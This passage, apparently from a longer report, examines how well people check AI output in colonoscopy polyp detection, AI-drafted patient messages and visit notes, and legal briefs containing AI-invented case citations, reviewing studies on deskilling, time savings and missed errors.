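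*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors took longer to withdraw the colonoscope with the software on. The comparison left out examinations in which the doctor took a biopsy or removed a polyp, so the removal of extra polyps can't explain the increase. The paper also cites a pooled analysis of randomised trials that found slightly longer withdrawal times. Some of the extra time may go on inspecting false alarms.

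Results from routine practice are less consistent. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists and measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which requires no laboratory result. With the software, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent for the seven less experienced doctors. The change for the six experienced doctors, from 28.3 to 26.7 per cent, was not significant. Pedersen and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of non-randomised studies and an international randomised trial in everyday practice that also found no benefit for experienced doctors.

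The largest study, by contrast, found that detection rose significantly with AI, whatever the doctor's skill. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that it covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration, which had equipped 42 randomly selected facilities with the software and used 97 others as controls. However, a study of that size can detect a very small improvement, so statistical significance is little guide to how much patients gained.

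The kind of adenoma that AI helps doctors find also matters. In the 685-patient trial, the gain was mainly in small ones. Doctors found adenomas of 5 mm or less in 33.7 per cent of patients with AI and 26.5 per cent without, and adenomas of 6 to 9 mm in 10.6 and 5.8 per cent. A 2023 trial summarised in Lam and Liblik's *Computer-aided detection does not improve neoplasm detection with colonoscopy* (2023) found no increase in advanced growths detected with AI.

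Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this could spoil the detection rate as a measure. The rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. If software points out tiny adenomas already in view, the rate can rise without the inspection getting any better. Neither of the two trials that Sánchez describes measured cancer cases or deaths.

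### Do doctors look around less?

Troya and colleagues showed 29 short colonoscopy clips to 21 people, about half of them novices, once with the software's boxes and once without, three weeks apart. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked. The median distance their eyes travelled fell from 249 to 233 cm with the software on. In the clips with no polyp, where people have to keep searching, it fell from 369 to 330 cm, or about 11 per cent.

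The software typically marked a polyp after 1.2 seconds, but people took about 2.9 seconds to respond with or without it. With the software, they also mistook normal lining for a polyp more often, in a median of six clips instead of four.

The researchers suspect that people were waiting for a box to appear. That is plausible, but the clips were too easy to show that looking around less made anyone miss a polyp, since participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps in both conditions. Participants also weren't steering a camera themselves. Radboud University Medical Center's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection* describes a completed study of endoscopists' gaze during real colonoscopies in 52 patients, a more realistic setting for the question.

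### The Polish study

If doctors search less when the software is on, they may become worse at searching without it. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software ran, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change.

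| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

From the last two rows of the table alone, AI appears to have raised detection by 2.9 points. But doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced, though that difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefit in the same way, because the doctors in their control groups had also become used to AI. However, the same pattern would appear if something unrelated to skill had lowered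 detection in both groups.

If doctors hurried, the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off alone could explain lower detection, with no loss of skill. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take patients from the waiting list. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of similar length. Doctors may not have hurried, though, since screening work had stopped and their total workload may have stayed the same. Withdrawal times would help to settle this, but the researchers had no data on them.

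Patients examined without AI were also slightly younger in the second period, which tends to lower detection, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for sex and age group changed the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69. The researchers couldn't adjust for every way in which patients from the waiting list differ from others, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

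The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors the rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be chance. The centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest, as they would if some of those rates had been high by luck. Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy didn't change (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Henry and East's doubt that finding more small adenomas does patients much good therefore applies here too, because if they are right, missing some does little harm.

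Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Doctors averaged about 39 diagnostic colonoscopies with AI in the second period, plus some in the excluded early weeks, which seems too few to erode decades of skill. The researchers suggest that people who rely on such tools become less motivated and less focused without them. A doctor might correct a lapse in attention the same day someone pointed it out, without the practice needed to rebuild a lost skill.

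A commentary published with the study, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". The researchers who ran the study were more cautious, and in their reply to letters about the paper they described the work as generating hypotheses. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors practise spotting less and can give more attention to exposing the whole lining or judging what they find. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Their account is reasonable, but if the Polish doctors had used the spare attention well, one would expect detection with AI to exceed the earlier 28.4 per cent.

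In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that the Polish detection rate could instead have understated the loss, because it didn't count sessile serrated lesions. These growths can also lead to cancer, and they are harder to recognise than ordinary adenomas.

### Later studies in Japan and Norway

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed the software in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 matched ones without it. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. Doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a modest loss of skill.

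Henry and East noticed a less reassuring difference in the same data, where doctors without the software found 31 invasive cancers and doctors with it found 16. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group answers that these cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, too large for the software to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. This seems more likely than doctors overlooking two-centimetre tumours because of boxes around small polyps, but a non-randomised study can't rule out that they did.

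The lower percentage of high-grade adenomas with AI is less concerning. The letters report 4.6 per cent without AI and 3.0 per cent with it, but the counts were 79 and 72 in groups of 2,356 patients each. The percentages don't match those counts as shares of patients and look like shares of the lesions found. If so, finding more small adenomas would lower the percentage even if no dangerous ones were missed.

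The Norwegian trial was a cleaner test of lost skill because each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the six experienced doctors, the detection rate was 28.3 per cent in the first phase and 27.2 per cent in the last, with three doing worse and three doing better. The less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but almost all of that rise disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. The three with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The trial excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding the smallest ones.

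Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop in unaided detection in the Polish study may be temporary. They tested doctors after the software was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. This difference could explain why the two studies disagree, but it doesn't explain the Japanese study, in which doctors also alternated between working with and without AI and their unaided detection didn't decline. Together, the three studies make a large, general loss of skill unlikely, though a smaller loss, or one limited to some doctors, remains possible.

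### When better aided checking costs unaided skill

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give a mathematical account of how such a loss could come about. They start with a standard measure of how well someone tells errors from acceptable work,

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a score on the normal curve. If the sources of evidence are independent, the squares add up, so *d′*² is the sum of what an untrained person could see, what trained skill adds, and what the software adds. A fixed share of skill fades in each period, and practice or training replaces it. Both cost money, and the organisation chooses how much to buy so as to minimise its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors.

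Their simulation compares three organisations that differ only in how good their software is. All allow 5 per cent false alarms.

| Software | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

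This happens because skill adds little while good software is running. By the model's formula, if the third organisation had kept as much skill as the first, it would have caught 99.9 per cent of errors instead of 99.3 while the software worked, and 75 per cent instead of 21.5 when it failed. The organisation stops paying for practice because it looks like poor value on every ordinary day, not because anyone in the simulation is lazy or short-sighted.

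On this account, using the software to be more thorough weakens people's unaided skill when the software supplies the same evidence as that skill and people practise less as a result. This loss affects patients if the software then fails before anyone can retrain. In Gan and Gan's simple example of this delay, a tenth of skill fades each period and new training takes four periods to help, so an organisation must start with 37 per cent more skill than it needs, because 1/0.9³ is about 1.37.

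Colonoscopy only partly meets these conditions. Doctors still examine every patient, and in the Polish study nearly half the colonoscopies after the change were unaided, so they had plenty of practice. The model therefore gives little reason to expect a sharp fall within three months, and Gan and Gan accept that the study can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. A clinic that never switches the software off is at greater risk. Detection there can suffer even if the software never breaks down, because doctors are always working unaided on any type of growth it can't recognise. Pedersen and colleagues mention inflammatory bowel disease as a possible case, since the software's training images may not have covered the changes the disease causes.

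Other professions try to prevent loss of skill by requiring practice. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled sessions with the AI off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

Patients examined in such sessions are more likely to have an adenoma missed. If a clinic switched the software off for one colonoscopy in ten and the pooled trial gain of 8.1 percentage points applied there, it would miss adenomas in about eight more patients for every 1,000 it examined. Doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who found no more polyps with the software on, would miss few or no additional adenomas.

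## Patient messages and visit notes drafted by AI

Software that writes for doctors is meant to save them time, unlike polyp-detection software, which frees no time for an endoscopist. The number of messages sent through patient portals, the websites where patients read their records and write to their doctors, rose by 157 per cent during the COVID-19 pandemic. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the volume has stayed high and that answering often runs past the end of the working day. Doctors also have to write a note on each visit. Since 2023, hospitals have been trying out language models that draft both replies and notes for a clinician to approve.

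### From draft to sign-off

Several of the early studies used a drafting tool built into the record system of the American company Epic. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked at Stanford. One model sorts the patient's message into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork), which determines the instructions for a second model, GPT-4. GPT-4 also receives the message, a few details such as age and allergies, and the last clinic note. The doctor sees the message and the draft together, clicks either "start with draft" or "start blank reply", then edits the text and sends it. Since GPT-4 receives only a small part of the record, a doctor who wants to check more than the wording has to open the rest.

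*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that drafts usually appeared within a minute at the University of California, San Diego. By default, the software also added a line telling the patient that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. The line is meant to disclose the use of AI, but it isn't evidence that anyone checked the contents, because the software adds it automatically.

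For visit notes, an "ambient scribe" records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and writes a note from the transcript. The doctor reads the note, corrects it and signs it. *For the record*, a review of the technology, cites a comparison in which signing in and starting the scribe took four to seven steps, and most products needed the doctor to copy and paste the note into the record. Some employers have another person check the note before it reaches the doctor. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a Massachusetts health system where a human scribe reviews and finalises the AI's note. This adds a second check, but it isn't independent if the scribe starts from the AI's draft.

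A doctor can check a drafted visit note against her own memory of the visit, a source independent of the AI that she lacks when checking a drafted reply to a patient's message. That memory fades, so a doctor who signs twenty notes in the evening remembers less of each visit than one who signs each note before the next patient comes in.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues ran a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, to test how well doctors check AI-drafted replies. They asked 20 practising primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 replies to common patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses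 for a child whose symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65 per cent of 20 doctors missed each error in the AI-drafted messages, and between 35 and 45 per cent sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only five doctors dealt with the missed ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four faulty drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

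Comparing the two percentages shows that for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the doctors edited it but left the error in. A hospital that measured checking by counting edits would have counted these doctors as careful. They may have made the tone warmer or cut a sentence, which they could do without considering whether the advice was right.

Nine in ten of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and three quarters thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, as Hollnagel's saw operator did after hundreds of safe cuts. They also think some doctors are so overworked that they will eagerly adopt anything that promises relief.

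The experiment was small. The doctors might have been less careful than usual because no real patient was waiting for an answer, or more careful because they knew researchers would look at their replies. More than one draft in five was wrong, which is probably a higher rate than in a real inbox. If doctors become less vigilant as a tool becomes more reliable, they could miss a larger share of the rarer errors, though there would be fewer to miss. The doctors also worked only from AI drafts, so the simulation can't show how often they would have overlooked the blood clot when writing the reply themselves.

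### Drafted replies in real inboxes

Clinicians do not use most drafts. In the Stanford pilot, 162 clinicians used an average of 20 per cent of the drafts available to them over five weeks in the summer of 2023. At a New York health system, 75 staff used 19.4 per cent between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Hu and colleagues' review includes two other hospital studies, with usage rates of 12 and 17.5 per cent. In the second, 2.6 per cent of drafts went out with little or no editing.

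That is far below the 35 to 45 per cent in the simulation. However, Biro's doctors were told to work on the draft, while doctors with a real inbox can click "start blank reply". Throwing away a bad draft protects the patient just as much as correcting it, but clinicians also throw away drafts for being too long or too effusive, so low use doesn't prove that they catch the dangerous ones.

Three studies timed the work with the record system's click log. "Reading" runs from opening the message to starting a reply, and "writing" runs from starting the reply to sending it.

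| | Replies begun from a draft | Reading time | Writing time | Length of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues (Stanford, before and after) | 20% | +6.7 s, not significant | +5.1 s, not significant | – |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues (San Diego, with and without access) | – | +21.8% | −5.9%, not significant | +17.9% |
| Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Groningen, draft text kept or blank reply) | 58% | 53 s against 34 s | 74 s against 88 s | 54 words against 34 |

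The San Diego study has the best design of the three. It randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to get the tool either immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who never got it. The study was planned to detect a 20 per cent saving in time, but reading took about a fifth longer and writing took about as long as before.

The Dutch figures show more clearly how doctors spent their time on each reply. Doctors who kept more than a tenth of the draft spent 19 seconds longer reading before they wrote than those who started blank, but they then wrote faster, so the totals were almost the same (153 and 157 seconds). The drafts they kept had a median length of 53 words, which takes about 13 seconds to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute. That leaves about six seconds, which isn't long enough to look much up in the patient's record, although doctors may have done some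 of their checking later, while editing.

The amount of text did increase. The Dutch doctors sent replies that were about 60 per cent longer in the same time. They chose when to use a draft and may have done so for questions that needed a long answer, but replies also became longer in San Diego, where the tool was introduced in random order. The time saved on typing seems to have gone partly into reading the draft and partly into saying more. Patients may appreciate the longer replies, although nobody had instructed the software to write them.

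Later work has not found the missing time savings. In New York, the time before staff dealt with a message fell by 6.76 per cent. But the system drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80 per cent that received no reply, so staff had extra text to look at. A team at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, and compared drafts by Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller systems with real replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) indicates that correcting a bad draft can use up the time that a good one saves.

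Clinicians may nonetheless be less tired. At Stanford, their average mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100 and their exhaustion scores also fell, although they spent as long on messages as before and used only one draft in five. Fewer than half the participants completed both surveys and there was no control group, so enthusiasm for a new tool could explain some of the improvement. A draft may also make a reply easier to write without making it quicker.

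### How much time scribes save

Estimates of the time ambient scribes save depend heavily on how researchers measure it. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a simulation of primary care in which documentation took 36.3 per cent of the encounter without a scribe and 11.2 per cent with one. But the whole encounter, including the time to review and correct the note, was not significantly shorter.

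*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports much smaller savings in a randomised trial of 238 outpatient doctors. For two months from November 2024, one group had Microsoft's DAX Copilot scribe, another had the Nabla scribe, and the third worked as usual. Time spent in notes fell by 9.5 per cent with Nabla compared with the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2). With DAX it fell by 1.7 per cent, which could easily be chance. These averages cover all visits, but the doctors used the scribes in only about three in ten, so the saving in those visits was probably larger.

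Other clinicians have also used scribes selectively. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a University of Wisconsin trial that the software's maker did not fund. Its 66 participants wrote 71,487 notes over 24 weeks, and Consultant360 reports that they used the AI for 38 per cent of those notes.

Studies without a comparison group can overstate how much time AI scribes save. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 doctors in which scribe users' time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes. Over the same period, doctors who didn't use the scribe went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so only about 12 seconds of the users' half-minute reduction could be attributed to the scribe. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies,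 found a clear overall reduction even when editing time was included. However, the results varied enormously between studies and were skewed in a way that can mean disappointing studies went unpublished.

Doctors' impressions of how much time an AI scribe saves are a poor substitute for measuring it. At the University of California, San Francisco, 86.5 per cent of doctors felt that the scribe had cut their documentation time. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI scribes save more time for high-documenting physicians* reports no strong association between the time doctors thought they had saved and the time they actually saved.

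### What doctors change before they sign

Doctors in the DAX and Nabla trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" (2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale), and there was one mild adverse event. These reports include only the errors that somebody noticed. If doctors overlook errors in notes as often as Biro's participants did in messages, the true rate would be about three times as high, but nobody in the trial planted errors to test this.

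*For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Review may work less well for newer AI scribes, because speech recognition errors often leave an odd word in the middle of a sentence, whereas a language model's mistakes tend to be in good English. *For the record* also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

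Edits to real notes give some idea of what doctors look for when they review AI drafts. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* covers 248 notes by 20 doctors. The AI's drafts had a median of 168 words. Doctors added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero, and overall they added about eight times as many words as they removed, so they were evidently paying some attention to what the drafts left out. Some of the additions were probably things doctors don't say aloud in front of a patient, such as suspicions about the diagnosis.

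The lack of deletions is harder to interpret. In at least half the notes, the doctor deleted nothing. The drafts may have contained few false statements, or the doctors may have been better at adding what they remembered than at questioning what was already written. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the drafts with the recordings. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that little research has even compared real drafts with the notes clinicians sign.

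Editing times suggest that clinicians review AI-drafted notes before accepting them. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that clinicians in an emergency department network typed 722 fewer characters in each AI-assisted note. But a within-person comparison of 164 clinicians found that active editing took about as long with the AI scribe (a median of 19.2 minutes) as without it (18.4 minutes). Some of the time saved on typing may have gone into checking, although a log of editing time can't show what clinicians were thinking about. Clinicians in the network also finished AI-assisted notes three to six hours sooner, when they presumably remembered more of the visit.

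When doctors use AI scribes, their signed notes can get longer even as they spend less time on them. Wong (2026) reports this result from a quality improvement study in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*. The next doctor to see the patient has more to read, which may offset some of the time saved. Logs of the first doctor's time don't include this extra reading.

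### Where the saved minutes went

The law of stretched systems predicts that clinics will use the time AI saves for more work. The best evidence is Rotenstein and colleagues' 2026 study in *JAMA*, which followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems. About a fifth of them had adopted an AI scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer in the record system overall, according to HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026). They also saw 0.49 more patients a week.

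If a clinician has 24 scheduled patient hours a week and an extra visit takes half an hour including paperwork, the scribe saves her roughly 48 minutes of documentation a week, and the additional half-visit takes up about 15 of those minutes. TechTarget reports that clinicians who used the scribe for at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes per eight hours and saw one more patient a week. On the same assumptions, they saved 82 minutes a week and spent 30 of them on the extra visit. In both cases, additional visits took up roughly a third of the time saved.

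It is less clear what happened to the rest. HealthDay reports no significant change in the time clinicians spent in the record system outside working hours, but *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that evening record work there fell by up to 16.6 per cent. "Up to" gives the most favourable result rather than the average, so the two findings may be closer than they look.

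Clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on the patient in the room. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers in Singapore timed nine clinicians in 169 consultations, some with the scribe and some without, using a standard timing method instead of computer logs. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, and the share of time clinicians spent making eye contact rose from 69.6 to 77.1 per cent. The total time per patient didn't change significantly.

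Tan and Heng conclude that scribes shift effort towards patients but don't speed up the clinic. That fits their data, but nine clinicians are too few to rule out a change of about a minute per patient, which would be enough for an extra appointment or two in a full day. Clinicians may also make more eye contact when they know someone is recording it, though this would apply with and without the scribe. A doctor who looks at the patient more may notice more, which is a valuable kind of thoroughness, but it doesn't make her more likely to find a mistake in the note.

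Billing has risen faster than the number of visits among doctors who use AI scribes. TechTarget's *Study: AI scribes boost physician productivity, increase revenue* reports an analysis by San Francisco researchers of nearly 1.2 million visits to 1,565 doctors. Doctors with scribes had 2.8 per cent more visits a week and 5.8 per cent more relative value units, the measure of work from which Medicare calculates doctors' pay. That is about 2.9 per cent more units per visit, so only about half of the increase in units came from more visits.

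The additional billing per visit could be legitimate if the scribe writes down work that a hurried doctor used to leave out, since the clinic can then bill for something it was already doing. It could also be upcoding, where a clinic bills for more than the visit justified. Insurers did not reject more claims, but that shows only that the paperwork satisfied them, and longer notes are more likely to satisfy insurers. The researchers say they still have to find out which explanation is correct. Either way, the additional billing needn't have used any of the time the doctor saved. The health system gained about $3,000 a year per doctor from the additional visits and billing together, so it has a reason to want more of both.

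So far, output has risen as the law of stretched systems predicts, but by less, since the extra visits account for only part of the time saved. But it is still early, and most of the clinicians chose to adopt the scribe. A manager who sees that scribe users can fit in one more patient a week may later expect it of everyone, which Rotenstein's averages couldn't show yet. If patients respond to longer, kinder replies by writing more often, doctors will end up with more messages, like the office worker whose voice recognition brought her more email. Pilots of five or six weeks are too short to show whether this happens.

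Clinicians may also keep the gain as relief, a use that the law leaves out. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the *JAMA* study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that savings this small are unlikely to explain the fall in burnout that earlier studies found. In the randomised trial, burnout scores improved about as much with DAX as with Nabla, although DAX saved hardly any time. Hollnagel's trade-off covers effort as well as time, and scribes may save more effort than time. Less exhausted doctors might check better, but none of these studies measured this.

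### Were doctors' own replies and notes any better?

Defenders of these tools can fairly object that tired clinicians wrote poor replies and careless notes long before AI, so an AI-drafted reply should be compared with what the same doctor would have written in a hurry between patients.

Studies comparing AI and human replies to patients have had mixed results. At NYU Langone, 16 primary care doctors rated 344 pairs of AI and human replies without knowing which was which, and NYU Langone's *AI tool successfully responds patient questions electronic health record* reports that the quality was similar. Hu and colleagues describe a study of questions about the retina in which GPT-4's answers were about as safe as specialists' answers, and answers a specialist produced with AI had the highest quality. In dermatology, both doctors and laypeople mostly preferred doctors' replies, though the AI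 was the older GPT-3.5.

The evidence on notes is more mixed. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* (2026) reports on a comparison in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which people wrote better notes than the AI. In the emergency department network, however, AI-assisted notes were better in at least one respect. They were much less likely to contain text copied forward from earlier notes, a very common shortcut that can keep an old mistake in the record for years.

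Most of these comparisons rate typical quality, but a rare mistake in an otherwise excellent reply can harm a patient. Hu and colleagues cite an oncology simulation in which about 7 per cent of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If doctors missed two thirds of those, as Biro's participants did with the four flawed drafts they were given, nearly 5 per cent of the replies based on drafts would go out with a dangerous error. Doctors writing unaided would do as badly only if they made errors that serious in almost one reply in twenty.

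That seems a lot, even for a tired doctor, but both inputs are doubtful. The 7 per cent comes from a 2024 study of invented cancer cases, and newer models probably do better. Doctors may reject dangerous drafts more readily than dull ones, and an interface that prompted them to check might lower the two-thirds figure. The most needed figure is the one for doctors working without AI. Researchers could get it by giving another group of doctors Biro's 18 messages without drafts and counting how many recognise the blood clot and the sick child.

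## Court filings with unchecked AI citations

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and anyone can look those decisions up. This makes citations easier to check than the advice in a reply drafted for a doctor to approve, which the doctor often can't verify quickly. Yet lawyers in several countries have filed briefs citing decisions that a language model invented, and in 2025 two American judges withdrew rulings with similar mistakes. The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York lawyer, ordered to produce the cases he had cited, went back to ChatGPT for summaries of them.

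### What a full check involves

The checker first finds the case and checks that its name, court, date and reference number belong together. She then looks for each quotation on the page cited and reads enough of the decision to see whether it supports the brief's point. Finally, she confirms that the decision is still good law, meaning no later court has overturned it and no new statute has replaced the rule it applied.

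The following times for a brief with 30 citations are illustrative and come from no real firm.

| Step | Minutes per citation, unaided | 30 citations, unaided | 30 citations, with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the case | 1 | 30 min | 5 min |
| Confirm the quotation and page | 2 | 60 min | 15 min |
| Read whether it supports the point | 8 | 240 min | 240 min |
| Confirm it is still good law | 2 | 60 min | 20 min |
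| Total | 13 | 6 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min |

A computer can easily look up a case and check a quotation against its text. Legal databases have also long flagged decisions that later courts criticised or overturned, but a lawyer must still read the flagged decisions because a court can overturn a decision on one point and leave the rest standing. Deciding whether a case supports an argument also requires reading it. A program can assess this, but legal research tools make mistakes, so someone would have to check the assessment.

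A lawyer who found the 30 cases herself has already done much of those four hours of reading while choosing them, whereas a lawyer who got the list from AI still has all of it to do.

### Lacey v. State Farm: two firms and no check

Lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey in her lawsuit against the insurer State Farm. In April 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired judge and the court-appointed special master for a dispute over documents, asked both sides for short briefs. The following account comes from C.D. Cal. (2025), the case file from the federal court for the Central District of California, which contains his order and the lawyers' sworn declarations.

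The senior lawyer, a partner at Ellis George, had a trial scheduled to start on 14 April, the day the brief was due. On 9 April he emailed his colleagues an outline with citations he had gathered partly with Google Gemini and two legal AI tools. He didn't mention the AI. An associate at K&L Gates, who had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards, wrote the brief from this outline. He verified the cases he had found himself, but believed somebody had already checked the ones in the outline. The K&L Gates partner gave "high-level comments" and presumed Ellis George would check the citations before filing. The Ellis George partner assumed the people drafting the brief had checked them.

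The two firms thus applied both of Hollnagel's rules about relying on earlier and later checkers, and nobody at either firm checked the outline's citations. About nine of the 27 citations in the brief were wrong.

The citations impressed Wilner, so he looked up two of the authorities. He could not find one of them, or the quoted passage in the other. He emailed the lawyers at about 4 p.m., and by about 6 p.m. they had filed a new version that addressed those two citations but still contained around half a dozen AI errors. The K&L Gates partner later explained that he had been confident the problem was limited to the citations Wilner had identified. Wilner thought the refiling was perhaps the worst part, because by then the lawyers had reason to check the rest.

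He then ordered one of the partners to review every citation personally. Three lawyers did so within three days and listed ten faulty citations, including some small slips that may have had nothing to do with AI. Two of the cases did not exist, six were real cases with faulty quotations, and two had only a wrong page number. Checking that each case existed would have found two of the ten. Checking the quotations and page numbers as well would have found all ten, and would take about 20 minutes with software, based on the illustrative times above.

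The corrections also contained errors. All three declarations cite the same two real cases in place of one of the invented ones, with the same mistakes in both citations. The Ohio case is in volume 91 of its series, not volume 9, and the New York case is in the state's Appellate Division reports, not the Atlantic Reporter. The senior partner said that he had compared his findings with his colleagues', so this was not an independent check in the sense used here, and having three people sign added little protection.

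### Ayinde and Al-Haroun: the specialist and the client

In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales gave a single judgment on two cases, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (Sharp, 2025).

Frederick Ayinde was seeking temporary housing from Haringey Council with help from a charitable law centre. The centre instructed a pupil barrister, a trainee in her final stage of qualifying, who wrote a claim citing five cases that do not exist. She denied using AI to research it. The court thought she had either included the fake citations deliberately or used AI despite her denial, but it did not decide which, so AI use in *Ayinde* was suspected but not proven.

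One invented case, *El Gendi*, carried a real reference number that belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. A person or program that checked only whether the number existed would have passed it. The claim also misstated a section of the Housing Act as requiring councils to provide accommodation during a review, when the section only allows them to. Checking the case citations would not have caught this error.

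The law centre relied on barristers as specialists, so its practice was not to verify their citations. The pupil said that nobody had checked any of her written work in the second half of her training, though her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision. The law centre and the pupil could therefore each point to somebody better placed to check.

The council's solicitor wrote on 4 February that he couldn't find the cases. The law centre asked the barrister for copies that day and several times afterwards, but never got them. A month later the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors" and asked the law centre to review it. The supervising solicitor told his paralegal to send it after changing "me" and "I" to "we". Like the doctors who edited faulty drafts but left the errors in, he changed the wording without addressing whether the contents were true.

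In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from two companies in the Qatar National Bank group. He did his own legal research, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor put it into a witness statement without checking it. A barrister also saw the documents and advised against making the application, but did not point out the fake citations. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that don't exist, including one attributed to the judge who was hearing the application. In many of the other 27, the case cited did not contain the words quoted from it, did not support the point, or was irrelevant to the subject.

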